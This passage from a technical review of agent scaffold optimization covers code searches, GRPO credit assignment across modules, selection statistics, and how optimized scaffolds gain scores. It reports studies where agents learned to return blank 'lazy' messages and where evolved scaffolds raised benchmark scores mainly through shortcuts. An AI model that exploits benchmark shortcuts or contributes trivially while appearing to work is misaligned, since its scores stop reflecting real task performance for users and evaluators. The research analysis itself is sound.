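| Text classification, three datasets | 40.9% for the best hand-designed scaffold | 48.6% |
| Olympiad mathematics, with a library of solved problems | 34.1% without the library, 37.5% with standard keyword search | 38.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, 81.8% for ForgeCode | 76.4% |
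| Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5% for Goose | 37.6% |

The classification result is the strongest. The optimized scaffold used 11,400 tokens of added context, while its closest hand-designed competitor used 50,800. On nine datasets not used in the search, the optimized scaffold averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the competitor.

In mathematics, most of the gain came from having access to the library, and searching over designs added 1.3 points over standard keyword search. The scaffold improved the scores of all five models tested, by 1.6 to 8.7 points. *Meta-Harness* describes all five as held out, but one was used to choose the winning scaffold, so only four were new.

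On the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard in March 2026, the optimized scaffold ranked second among agents using Opus 4.6 and first among those using Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the higher score of ForgeCode, the top Opus 4.6 agent, from its public code. The search and the final measurement used the same 89 tasks, and the scaffold led Terminus-KIRA and Goose by at most two tasks. Lee and colleagues checked for overfitting by looking for task-specific text in the evolved code, but this wouldn't catch a general strategy that happens to suit these tasks.

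These results seem to contradict the finding that earlier designs don't help. A further experiment on text classification largely resolves this.

| Information for the proposer | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None from earlier candidates | 34.0% | 44.2% |
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

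Past code and scores added almost nothing here either. The improvement came from the traces, which El and colleagues' proposers didn't have. Stronger models probably matter too, since Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026. With the same proposer model and number of evaluations, GEPA reached 40.2% at best.

### When a search repays its cost

A search costs money before the new agent has answered a single real question. Let C₀ be the cost of the search, c₀ and a₀ the old agent's cost per question and accuracy, and c₁ and a₁ the same for the new agent. Under the cost model of El and colleagues, the two agents have the same cost per correct answer after

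n = C₀ / (c₀a₁/a₀ − c₁)

questions. Suppose the search costs $30. The old agent costs 1 cent a question and gets 60% right, and the new one costs 1.1 cents and gets 72% right. The search breaks even after 30,000 questions. If the new agent costs 1.2 cents or more, it never does, because the higher running cost cancels the gain in accuracy.

In the experiments, the search broke even only on the reading and general-knowledge benchmarks, after about 15,000 questions, and only when the proposer saw just the seven standard designs. The models were old and cheap, and the calculation puts no value on a correct answer beyond the cost of getting it, so a developer who needs accuracy could reasonably pay for a search to answer far fewer questions.

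These searches scored designs only on accuracy, so they didn't penalize useless calls. The new designs cost more per question on average than the standard ones. The most expensive designs came from proposers that saw all earlier designs, yet those proposers' best designs were less accurate than the best from proposers that saw none. Some of the extra calls may have been useful, but the higher costs may also partly reflect waste.

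### Conflicts that a code search can remove

A code search could resolve the conflict between the report-writing agent's planner and its twenty-call limit if the developer lets the search edit the control flow. It could change the code to give the planner the number of calls remaining, or to return the latest draft when fewer than four remain, which is too few for another revision. Either edit meets the checklist's condition about changing the conflicting parts, provided the search set includes questions on which the agent reaches the limit.

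A code search can also make repairs that need two changes to work, such as having the planner label newspaper articles as opinion and the checker keep articles with that label. A coding agent can write both changes in one edit. DGM could also make them in separate iterations, because its archive keeps child agents that haven't improved on their parents.

Whether a search discourages waste within a run depends on what it measures. In text classification, Lee and colleagues looked for scaffolds that no other candidate beat on both accuracy and the amount of context used. If a search used a similar standard with cost in place of context, a version of the report-writing agent without the loop that adds and deletes sources would beat an otherwise equal version with it, and nobody would have to choose a penalty per dollar.

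The hyperagents that predicted paper acceptances and trained robots had to do well at both tasks, because the sampling rule used their average score. An edit that improved the predictions but ruined the robot's rewards would have made its agent less likely to be chosen as a parent. Most of the other searches used a single kind of task, so they selected less strongly against rules that work for one kind and fail for another.

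A design may be consistent for reasons other than selection. Lee and colleagues observe that coding models tend to write coherent algorithms rather than collections of special cases, so a scaffold's parts may fit together because one capable model wrote them. If so, the first candidate would be about as consistent as the sixtieth, which one could check by counting conflicts in both. Ren and colleagues describe an agent, Live-SWE-Agent, that changes its own tools in the middle of a task. These changes take effect before anyone compares them with alternatives on other tasks, so any consistency they have must come mostly from the model.

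None of these searches scores two tasks together for consistency, so they leave inconsistencies like the one in the advice to the town council. A coding agent could convert a project's dates to one format in one task and convert them back in the next. It could pass both tasks if each started from a fresh copy of the project and the tests accepted either format.

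## Reinforcement learning across several model calls

A model may still respond badly to the input it gets from a better prompt or program. Reinforcement learning changes how the model responds by adjusting its weights according to the scores of finished runs.

### How a reward changes the weights

GRPO, the method that GEPA's developers chose for their comparison, scores several attempts at the same task against each other. If rollout i earns the reward r<sub>i</sub>, its *advantage* is

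A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and the standard deviation cover all the rollouts in the group.

Suppose the report-writing agent answers the speed-camera question four times and a grader gives the reports 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so a good report has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a bad one has (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Training makes every token of the first and fourth outputs more probable and every token of the other two less probable. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes it for drifting from a reference version.

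The effect of a reward depends on the other rewards in its group. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the one success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all four reports fail, every reward equals the mean and the group has no effect on the weights, so an agent learns nothing from tasks that it always fails.

### Sharing one reward among several modules

The original GRPO trains on single model calls. An agent makes several calls per rollout, with different prompts, and the number of calls varies. Ziems and colleagues adapted the method to group calls by the module that made them and their order within the rollout. For example, the planner's first calls in all the rollouts form one group, and its second calls form another. Each call receives the final reward of its rollout.

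In the speed-camera example, suppose the checker rejects only the first draft in rollouts 1 and 2, which take ten calls each, and accepts the first draft in rollouts 3 and 4, which take six each. The group of first planner calls has four members, with advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The group of second planner calls has only two members, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the method can repeat members to fill the group. The calls form ten groups in all, two each for the planner, writer and checker, and four for the searcher.

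Every call in rollout 1 gets an advantage of +1, even a search that found nothing useful. The comparison within a group is also less fair than in ordinary GRPO, where all the outputs respond to the same prompt. The writer receives different notes in each rollout, so a mediocre draft based on excellent notes can get a higher advantage than a good draft based on poor ones.

Another version keeps each run together as one unit and divides the update by the length of the whole run, which gives a long report more weight than a short search query. The grouped version divides each call's update by that call's own length. On HoVer, the benchmark on finding documents to check a claim, the whole-run version scored 75.3 and the grouped version scored 71.0. But Ziems and colleagues also changed the loss function and tuned the group and batch sizes for the whole-run version, so the difference may have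 little to do with grouping.

### Combining training with prompt optimization

Ziems and colleagues trained two models with about 8 billion weights each on three programs. The HoVer program alternates between a note-taking module and a query-writing module over four searches. PAPILLON has one module that removes private details from a user's request and sends it to a stronger outside model, and another that writes the reply using that model's answer. The Banking77 program sorts messages from bank customers with a single model call. All the modules in a program shared one set of added weights. Each training run had 750 steps, with four tasks per step and twelve rollouts per task, for a total of 36,000 rollouts.

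They also tried optimizing the prompts with MIPROv2 first, then fixing them and training the weights.

| Program and model | Untrained | Prompts only | Weights only | Prompts, then weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 68.3 |
| HoVer, Qwen3 8B | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| PAPILLON, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 |
| PAPILLON, Qwen3 8B | 78.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
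| Banking77, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.4 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Banking77, Qwen3 8B | 64.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 69.1 |
| Average | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

On average, programs scored 3.4 points higher with both methods than with prompt optimization alone, and 2.2 points higher than with training alone. The benefit was clearest on HoVer with Llama, where training alone added only 0.7 points but training after prompt optimization added 4.9. Ziems and colleagues explain that a weak agent rarely produces runs worth reinforcing, and better prompts supply more of them. Qwen did better on PAPILLON with training alone, but PAPILLON scores varied by several points between repeated runs. Training took about 37 GPU-hours on average, and prompt optimization took 1.4.

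In some runs, one module seems to have learned to write output that helped another. In one HoVer task, part of the claim the agent had to check was that a field was named after the American footballer Eli Manning. Before training, the note-taking module recorded this as a fact, although no page had confirmed it. After training, it wrote that the search results didn't mention such a field, which gave the query writer the missing item to search for. In another task, the untrained query writer refused to search again because the notes already seemed to support the claim. Nobody had scored the notes, so the note-taking module could have learned to report missing evidence only from the final reward. Ziems and colleagues picked these examples from tasks where training had helped, so they don't show how common such changes were.

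### One model, several models, or one role at a time

An early module can learn from its effect on later ones if its reward depends on how they use its output. The HoVer program meets this condition, and its modules all share one model. Sharing a model takes fewer resources than using separate ones, but training one module also changes the others.

Using a separate model for each role avoids this side effect. An early module can still learn from the final reward, but it has to adapt to partners that are also changing. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a *Thinker* writes out reasoning that a *Solver* uses to answer a mathematics problem. One pair combined Olmo 3 7B with the much smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B. Training both on the final reward raised their accuracy on MATH500 from 73.6% to 87.2%. A pair that used Olmo in both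 roles reached 87.0%.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Minds*, trained one role at a time. Their system answers questions about tables with a planner, a coder that writes and runs a program, and an answerer. To find good plans, they ran the untrained system many times and kept the plans that had led to a correct answer. They then trained the planner with the reward

0.1 × correct format + 0.9 × similarity to a kept plan,

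where similarity is BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that researchers developed for judging translations. Next they trained the coder using the trained planner's plans, and rewarded it mainly for code that ran, used similar operations to code from successful runs, and produced similar output. They trained the answerer last, almost entirely on whether its answer was correct.

This planner gets only indirect information about its effect on the coder. The later roles help decide which plans count as good, but they do so before their own training. A plan counts as good if even one run based on it ends in a correct answer. The planner's reward for a new plan doesn't depend on whether the coder can use it, and a plan that would suit the coder better can even score lower because it is worded differently.

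Role-by-role training nevertheless gave good results. With Qwen3 8B, the trained three-role system scored 57.4% on a benchmark of table questions, while a single model that Zhou and colleagues trained with ordinary GRPO to answer directly scored 53.7%. Before training, they scored 47.4% and 42.0%, so training improved the single model slightly more. The same was true of two of the other four models. The comparison therefore supports dividing the work into three roles at least as much as it supports training them role by role. A better test would be to train the same three roles together on the final answer.

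### When a module does nothing

Poor credit assignment is probably the main reason training on a final reward can leave an agent fragmented, with modules whose learned behaviors serve no common result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns per task. If such an agent fails because of one bad tool call at turn 3, dozens of sound later calls get the same penalty. Only seven of the 42 papers that the survey audits in full have methods that address how one agent's action affects the others.

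This problem can occur with only two modules. Suppose a planner passes its plan to a writer that can also run searches, and four rollouts again earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. In the first rollout, the planner returns a blank page and the writer produces a good report anyway. In the fourth, the planner returns a useful plan that the report depended on. Both planner calls receive the full reward of 1 and an advantage of +1, so training reinforces the blank page as strongly as the useful plan.

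These errors tend to cancel out over many rollouts. If blank pages lead to good reports exactly as often as real plans do, their positive and negative advantages balance, and training makes blank pages neither more nor less likely. A shared reward therefore neither favours a useless module nor corrects it, so even a small bias elsewhere in the training can determine whether the planner keeps planning.

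### Lazy agents

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found such a bias in ReMA, a mathematics system in which two agents take turns. A *meta-thinking agent* sets the next step and monitors progress, and a *reasoning agent* carries out the step. They share one set of weights but have different instructions, and every turn gets the same final reward.

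Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's influence by hiding one of its messages from the model and recording how much the model's prediction of the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero, and it often returned a blank message or repeated what the other agent had written. Accuracy on MATH500 was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. With instructions against trivial replies, it was 75.6%. These differences amount to a few problems, so the loss of influence is the more convincing result.

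Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective, which divides each run's update by its number of turns. Suppose two runs start identically and both succeed, one in two turns and the other in four. Each turn gets half of the run's advantage in the short run and a quarter in the long one, so, other things being equal, the choice that led to the short run is reinforced twice as strongly. Runs with lazy replies were shorter on average early in training, so the objective favoured them.

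Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that the division penalises short failed runs more than long ones, although they say it softens the penalty for short ones. A penalty divided by two is larger than the same penalty divided by four. The bias should therefore favour laziness only if lazy runs succeed often enough.

Their remedy removes the division and adds a bonus for messages that influence the next one. It averages the influence of similar messages from different runs so that the measurement depends less on wording. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns a reward if hiding the earlier work makes a correct final answer more probable, or a wrong one less probable. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

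| System | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, untrained | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Two agents, ReMA | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| One agent, GRPO | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Two agents, with the remedy | 58.43 | 62.49 |

Two agents did worse than one under ReMA's training but better than one with the remedy. Zhang and colleagues removed each part of the remedy separately and tested the 7B model on four of the benchmarks. The full version averaged 50.0% accuracy. The average fell to 45.0% when they kept the division by turns, 43.6% without the influence bonus, and 47.2% without restarts. Two of these benchmarks have only a few dozen problems each, but the four versions ranked in the same order on every benchmark, apart from one tie.

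A lazy agent wastes calls and may lower accuracy, but it doesn't necessarily make a system less coherent. If the meta-thinking agent does all the work, it makes every decision and has no other agent to conflict with. The influence bonus encourages the second agent to contribute again, which makes conflict possible. The bonus also rewards any influence, including a misleading message that changes what the other agent does next, so the final reward still has to distinguish help from interference.

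### Counterfactual credit

Li and colleagues measure usefulness more directly. They compare the reward of the full run with the reward when one agent is missing:

credit = reward with the agent − reward without it.

The second number for the Thinker comes from having the Solver answer the problem alone. Applied to the planner and writer, this method would distinguish the blank page from the useful plan.

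| Rollout | Planner's output | Reward | Planner's advantage under shared reward | Reward of writer alone | Planner's counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blank page | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Plan that makes no difference | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Misleading plan | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | Useful plan | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The planner now earns nothing for a blank page and is penalized only for a misleading plan. Without the Solver there would be no answer to score, so Li and colleagues give the Solver a mixture of the team's reward and the reward it earns when working alone.

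In the experiments with GRPO, counterfactual credit beat a shared reward on MATH500 for all four models, but by only 1.0 to 2.2 points. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, it gained 10 to 15 points for three models and lost 12.5 for the fourth. With GSPO, a related training method, Olmo 3 7B did better on MATH500 with the shared reward (87.0% against 84.4%). Each result comes from a single training run, and counterfactual credit used extra computation to score the runs without the Thinker.

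Li and colleagues also removed the Thinker from three of the trained pairs. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 4.6, 1.4 and 1.6 points, so these Solvers used the Thinker's reasoning. But all three pairs were trained with counterfactual credit, so the test doesn't show that a shared reward would have made the Thinker lazier.

One of their proofs helps explain the modest gains. If the Solver's solo run doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, subtracting that run's reward can reduce noise in the updates but doesn't change their average. The proof compares this with subtracting nothing, but GRPO already subtracts the group's mean, which removes some of the same noise.

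Counterfactual credit can also miss joint contributions. If an agent has two checkers and both catch the same error, removing either one changes nothing, so each gets zero credit even though the agent needs at least one of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that removing one role at a time can give biased results when roles interact in complicated ways.

### Written credit in LangMARL

*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a critic to assign credit. The critic reads the record of a complete run and describes how each agent helped or hurt the result. Other model calls turn these descriptions into suggested changes, combine the suggestions from several runs and rewrite each agent's instructions. The weights don't change, so LangMARL is a prompt optimizer, but it tests whether assigning credit to each agent separately helps.

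In the main ablation, Yao and colleagues replaced the separate credit with one global reward for all agents. They report a clear drop in performance in two cooperative games: Overcooked-AI, where two cooks share a kitchen, and Pistonball, where a row of pistons moves a ball. They show this drop only in charts. The learning curves on other tasks were also less stable without separate credit.

In the reported results, LangMARL scored 148.9 in the Overcooked layout where neither cook can finish a dish alone, compared with 138.5 for the next-best method and 104.2 for a method that learns from team-level feedback. In Pistonball, its lead over the next-best method grew from 3.7 points with 10 pistons to 8.6 with 20. We would expect this if crediting each agent separately matters more in larger teams, but the methods also differ in other ways.

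A critic that reads only the text record can misjudge what caused an outcome. Zhang's survey includes a proof that text records alone may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent always takes action A in one of two hidden situations and action B in the other, and always succeeds. The record doesn't show what would have happened if it had swapped them. To find out, someone has to restore the situation as it was before the action and try the alternative.

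### What stays fixed during training

Developers can also train a model inside the scaffold they will ship it with, as Step-DeepResearch and AgentCPM-Report did. The model then learns to work with that scaffold's tools, prompts and limits. The experiments above differ in how much of the system they train.

| System | Trained | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| HoVer program (Ziems and colleagues) | Added weights shared by the note-taking module and the query writer | Search engine, prompts, control flow |
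| PAPILLON (Ziems and colleagues) | Added weights shared by the module that rewrites the request and the one that writes the reply | Outside model (GPT-4.1 mini), prompts, control flow |
| Two-agent mathematics (Zhang and colleagues) | Weights shared by both agents | Each agent's instructions, order of turns |
| Mixture-of-Minds, first stage (Zhou and colleagues) | Planner | Coder, answerer, prompts, order of steps |
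| LangMARL (Yao and colleagues) | Each agent's written instructions | Model weights |

PAPILLON is a small example of a model that learns to direct another. The trained model decides what to ask GPT-4.1 mini, whose weights don't change. The reward depends on the quality of the final reply and on how much private information leaked, so the trained model has to learn which requests get useful answers without revealing too much. Freezing GPT-4.1 mini makes this easier, because the same request keeps getting similar answers throughout training. But it also means that GPT-4.1 mini never learns to ask for a detail it needs.

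### Reinforcement learning and the checklist

When every call shares the final reward, training meets the condition that the score depends on the whole agent. Mixture-of-Minds does not meet this condition when it trains its planner, because it rewards plans for resembling earlier ones.

Training can change the behavior of every module with trainable weights, including the planner and the checker in the conflict over newspaper articles. It could teach the checker to keep useful articles even if its prompt still includes an instruction to delete them. This would resolve the conflict, but anyone who read the prompts would think it was still there.

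Reinforcement learning could also find fixes that require two modules to change together. Suppose that, by chance, the planner labels articles as opinion in 5% of rollouts and the checker independently spares labelled articles in 5%. Both would happen in 0.25% of rollouts, or about 90 times in 36,000. GEPA would probably discard either change on its own, but reinforcement learning can strengthen both behaviors when they occur in the same successful run.

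The surrounding program still limits what training can do, since training can't add the number of remaining calls to the planner's prompt. The checker could still learn to compensate indirectly. It receives the notes file, which grows with each round of searching, so it could learn to accept adequate drafts when the file is long. That would keep some runs from hitting the twenty-call limit, but the behavior could fail if a developer changed the limit or the layout of the notes.

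Training also provides far more feedback than a code search that tests 60 candidates, although each rollout still produces only one number for all its calls. The tasks were less varied, since Ziems and colleagues trained each program on 111 to 500 examples of a single kind of task, and Zhang and Li used only mathematics in their two-agent experiments. A behavior corrected by training requires no extra computation when the program runs.

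Training doesn't help with inconsistencies that appear only when runs are compared. Suppose the agent answers the town council's question four times, recommending speed humps twice and cameras twice, and the grader gives each report 0.80. All four advantages are zero, so GRPO doesn't train the agent to favor either recommendation.

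## How strong the selection was

An optimizer can score the right thing and still keep an inconsistency if its selection is too weak to separate versions with it from versions without it. Selection is stronger when the optimizer makes more choices by score and luck decides fewer of them.

### Counting the choices

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that choosing one of N fixed candidates supplies at most log₂ N bits, so the best of eight training runs supplies at most three. The best of 20 scaffolds supplies at most about 4.3 bits, and doubling the number of candidates raises the limit by only one bit. The 30 designs in each search by El and colleagues allowed at most 4.9 bits.

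Even 4.3 bits is generous. A second search with the same proposer would produce 20 different candidates, so what selection reliably adds is a shift towards the better end of what that proposer tends to write. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) measures selection in living populations in a similar way, by comparing the frequency of each type before selection, q<sub>i</sub>, with its frequency afterwards, q′<sub>i</sub>:

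D = Σ<sub>i</sub> q′<sub>i</sub> log₂(q′<sub>i</sub> / q<sub>i</sub>).

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n for a search that keeps the best of n candidates. With n = 20, the formula gives 2.05 nats, or about 3 bits.

Selection adds up over repeated rounds if each round builds on the previous winner. Twenty rounds that each keep the best of three candidates supply at most 20 × log₂ 3 ≈ 32 bits of selection. Generating all 60 candidates independently and keeping one supplies at most log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits.

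### A prompt search and a training run

The HotpotQA runs in which Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO allow a rough count of each method's bits. GEPA called its proposer 64 times. Each surviving edit cost 300 validation rollouts, so the total of 6,871 rollouts implies that about 20 edits survived the first test. Every round involved choosing a parent from at most 21 candidates and then accepting or rejecting its child, and at the end GEPA chose one candidate to return. An upper limit on the bits is therefore

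64 × (log₂ 21 + 1) + log₂ 21 ≈ 350.

The true figure is lower, because the pool started with one candidate and GEPA picked parents partly at random.

If every reward in the GRPO run marked a rollout as right or wrong, its 24,000 rewards supplied up to 24,000 bits, nearly 70 times GEPA's limit. Ranking the two methods by bits would have put them in the wrong order, since GRPO raised the score by 1 point and GEPA raised it by 20. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, though, because a reward adjusts the probability of one rollout's outputs while GEPA's choices keep or discard whole programs.

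### Improvement that choosing doesn't supply

The number of bits of selection limits how precisely an optimizer can pick among its candidates, but not how good those candidates are. Mao and colleagues took a partly trained language model and continued its training in 16 separate runs, using random rewards that carried no information about which answers were correct. Accuracy on arithmetic problems started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 4.5 points, but one run reached 80.0%. Picking that run out of 16 takes only four bits. The ability to improve that much was already in the model, since an earlier version trained on the same outputs and rewards never got above 9.5%.

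The count also leaves out information that comes from text. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) studies a learner that has to find good actions from written feedback, without ever seeing a reward. GEPA's proposer is similar, though it also receives a score. On one benchmark, GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score after six training rollouts, the number needed to test a single edit. Hardly any selection could have happened by then, so the improvement must have come mainly from what the proposer wrote.

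*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) did not use scores to choose between scaffold versions. A model solved 60 tasks from five benchmarks, read the full records, including the scores, and rewrote its own scaffold. The new version replaced the old one if it ran and met a few formal conditions, such as a limit on added lines. After five rounds, the scaffolds that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote scored an average of 4.95 points higher than the 49-line original on held-out tasks across three separate searches. GLM-5.3's scaffold gained 5.26 points.

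In the first round, all three of GPT-5.6 Sol's searches added limits on the length of command output, limits on running time and a way to shorten long histories. The searches used the same training tasks, so similar failures came up each time, but the fixes evidently drew on knowledge the model already had. In a later round of one search, it noted that a model checking its work in the same conversation tends to repeat its earlier reasoning. Without first going through a series of discarded reviewers, it then wrote one that starts afresh with only the task and the files.

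### Design and selection by success

Grace groups deliberate design with selection for success, but for scaffolds the two should be considered separately because they remove different inconsistencies. A proposer that understands a conflict can fix it even if it has never lowered a score. For example, it might foresee that the town council could get opposite advice in successive years and add a rule for weighing police records against insurance claims. Selection can remove a conflict that nobody understands, but only if the conflict lowers the score.

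Design also fails differently, because the designer can misread a problem and make it worse. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model in Xu's experiment, wrote code that deleted old parts of the conversation, including users' requests. The agent's runs grew longer because it was missing information it needed. Luna mistook this for pointless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three rounds. Its final scaffold scored 9.23 points below the original, partly because this code deleted instructions that the rest of the scaffold needed.

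GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar mistake when it continued one of its searches on new tasks. Its last edit added a rule that ended a task as soon as the agent had sent the user a message. The agent had solved 8 of 20 held-out tasks in which the situation changes after the first message, but it solved none with the new rule. The proposer had read no records of such tasks. Comparing scores would have helped only if the comparison had included tasks of this kind.

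A consistent scaffold is therefore weak evidence for the coherence argument unless selection made it consistent. To separate the effect of selection from that of the proposer, one could run the search twice with the same proposer, once accepting edits by score and once accepting every edit that executes. If both scaffolds are equally consistent, selection probably contributed little to their consistency.

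### How luck decides between candidates

Suppose a search tests each version of the report-writing agent on n = 60 questions, and the version passes each with probability p = 0.5. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.25/60) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 points.

If 20 versions all have a true score of 50%, some will still score higher than others by luck. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the winner will appear about 12 points better than it is, and the search will have used its 4.3 bits of selection to pick the luckiest version. When El and colleagues showed the proposer only the standard designs, the winners averaged 60.0 on the search questions and 55.9 on new ones. Luck of this kind may explain part of the difference.

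Running every task r times divides the standard error by √r. The standard error is also smaller when results are nearly certain, because the variance of a single run, p(1 − p), is 0.25 for a task that a version passes half the time but only 0.0475 for one it passes 95% or 5% of the time.

| Chance of passing each of 60 tasks | Runs per task | Standard error (points) | Average overstatement for the best of 20 (points) |
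|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 6.5 | 12.1 |
| 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| 95% or 5% | 1 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| 95% or 5% | 4 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Both remedies have limits. Running each task four times raises the number of rollouts from 1,200 to 4,800, and it doesn't correct for a poor choice of tasks. A task that every version passes adds almost no noise, but it can't show which version is better unless the versions differ in something else, such as cost.

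GEPA's first test, on three tasks, is much noisier. If the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task, an edit that changes nothing has a 34% chance of looking like an improvement. About 31% of the HotpotQA edits passed, so the pass rate alone doesn't show that the test selected good edits. The 300 validation tasks are a better filter. Even at a 50% success rate, the best of 21 equally good candidates would score only about 5.5 points too high by luck. GEPA's 20-point gain was measured on held-out questions, which were not used to choose the candidate.

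### Detecting the add-and-delete loop

The loop that adds and deletes sources costs 6 points at a penalty of 0.1 per dollar. To find this loss, an optimizer has to compare two scores, each with its own error. If the quality grades are as noisy as coin flips, the standard error of the difference on 60 tasks is

√2 × 6.5 ≈ 9.1 points,

which is larger than the loss. The version without the loop would score higher in about 74% of single comparisons, so an optimizer that keeps the higher score would make the wrong choice about a quarter of the time. An optimizer that demanded the usual 95% confidence would miss the difference about nine times in ten. Even a drop as large as GPT-5.6 Luna's would be only about one standard error in such a comparison.

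A larger search doesn't solve this. If one of 20 candidates lacks the loop and the candidates are otherwise equal, it wins about 21% of the time, compared with 5% if the winner were random. With four runs per task, it wins about half the time.

The number of tasks needed to detect a true difference d comes from

n = 2p(1 − p)z² / d²,

where z is 1.96 for an even chance of detection at 95% confidence, and 2.80 for an 80% chance. Here d is 0.06 if the loop occurs on every task.

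| Situation | Tasks per version, even chance | Tasks per version, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip grades, loop on every task | about 530 | about 1,090 |
| Nearly certain grades (95% or 5%), loop on every task | about 100 | about 210 |
| Coin-flip grades, loop on a third of tasks | about 4,800 | about 9,800 |

With coin-flip grades, repeated runs count as much as new tasks, so running each of the 60 tasks nine times would also give an even chance. The last row is probably the most realistic, since few questions will make the planner and the checker disagree. When the loop occurs on a third of the tasks, the average loss falls to 2 points and the number of tasks needed rises ninefold.

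The developer could get the same information from far fewer runs by comparing costs separately from quality. The loop adds $0.60 to every run where it occurs, but noise in the quality grades hides this in the combined score. Suppose the loop occurs on every task and other costs vary by about $0.30 from run to run. On 60 tasks, the standard error of the cost difference is then about $0.05, and the loop's added cost is about eleven standard errors. Five tasks would be enough to detect it.

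## What the higher score consists of

An optimized agent can score higher, by more than luck would explain, without pursuing the task better. It may just use more computation, or it may rely on a *shortcut*, a feature of the benchmark that raises the score without improving performance of the intended task. For example, if the search engine listed a government report first for every question in the search set, the report-writing agent could gain points by always citing the first result. This rule would fail on any question where the first result was an advertisement.

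### Splitting a gain into three parts

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a gain comes from each source by adding two versions to the usual comparison between the original scaffold and the evolved one. The *compute-matched baseline* is the original scaffold given as much computation per task as the evolved scaffold uses. If the evolved scaffold makes ten times as many model calls, the original runs ten times on each task, and a majority vote or another suitable rule combines the answers. The *neutralized* scaffold is the evolved one with only its shortcuts disabled.

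If S is a version's average score on the search set, the three components are

T = S(compute-matched baseline) − S(original),

O = S(evolved) − S(neutralized),

G = S(neutralized) − S(compute-matched baseline).

The total gain, S(evolved) − S(original), is the sum of three parts. T is the part that extra computation could have produced without any search. O is the part that depends on shortcuts, which Ding and colleagues call overfitting, and G is the remainder.

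Suppose a search raises the report-writing agent's score from 0.60 to 0.80. The evolved agent writes three drafts and combines them, always cites the first search result, and keeps better notes. Running the original agent three times and combining its drafts gives 0.66, so T is 0.06. Disabling the rule to always cite the first result lowers the evolved agent's score to 0.71, so O is 0.09. That leaves 0.05 for G, a quarter of the gain.

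A language-model agent searches for the shortcuts by reading the evolved code, the prompts and the available run records, and a person reviews its proposals. The agent looks for constant answers, lookup tables, code that bypasses the model, and rules fitted to how the benchmark's makers built its tasks. Because it can miss some of these, Ding and colleagues treat O as a lower bound on overfitting and G as an upper bound on general improvement. When the audit finds no shortcut, any luck in the winner's score is also counted in G. The significance test doesn't prevent this, because it compares the winner with the original without accounting for the candidates that lost.

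A gain from greater coherence would normally appear in G. If an optimizer stopped the planner and the checker from adding and deleting the same sources, the agent could make useful searches with the saved calls and write better reports without extra computation. But better notes or a more reliable search tool would also raise G, so a large G is only a reason to look for greater coherence.

### Where the gains came from

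Ding and colleagues analysed 25 combinations of optimizer, benchmark and executor. The optimizers were Lee and colleagues' code search, Lin and colleagues' search over several kinds of component, and SkillOpt, which edits only a document of advice for the model. In 21 combinations, the gain on the search set was statistically significant. Averaged over these 21, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, leaving 32% that neither explains. In 14 of the 21, shortcuts and extra computation together accounted for more than half of the gain.

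The benchmarks differ so much that the overall average describes none of them well. The percentages below are averages of the individual results, rounded.

| Benchmark | Task | Significant gains | Shortcuts | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household jobs in a text-based simulator | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath | Multiple-choice questions on research-level mathematics | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
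| CREATE | Lists of varied, valid answers | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
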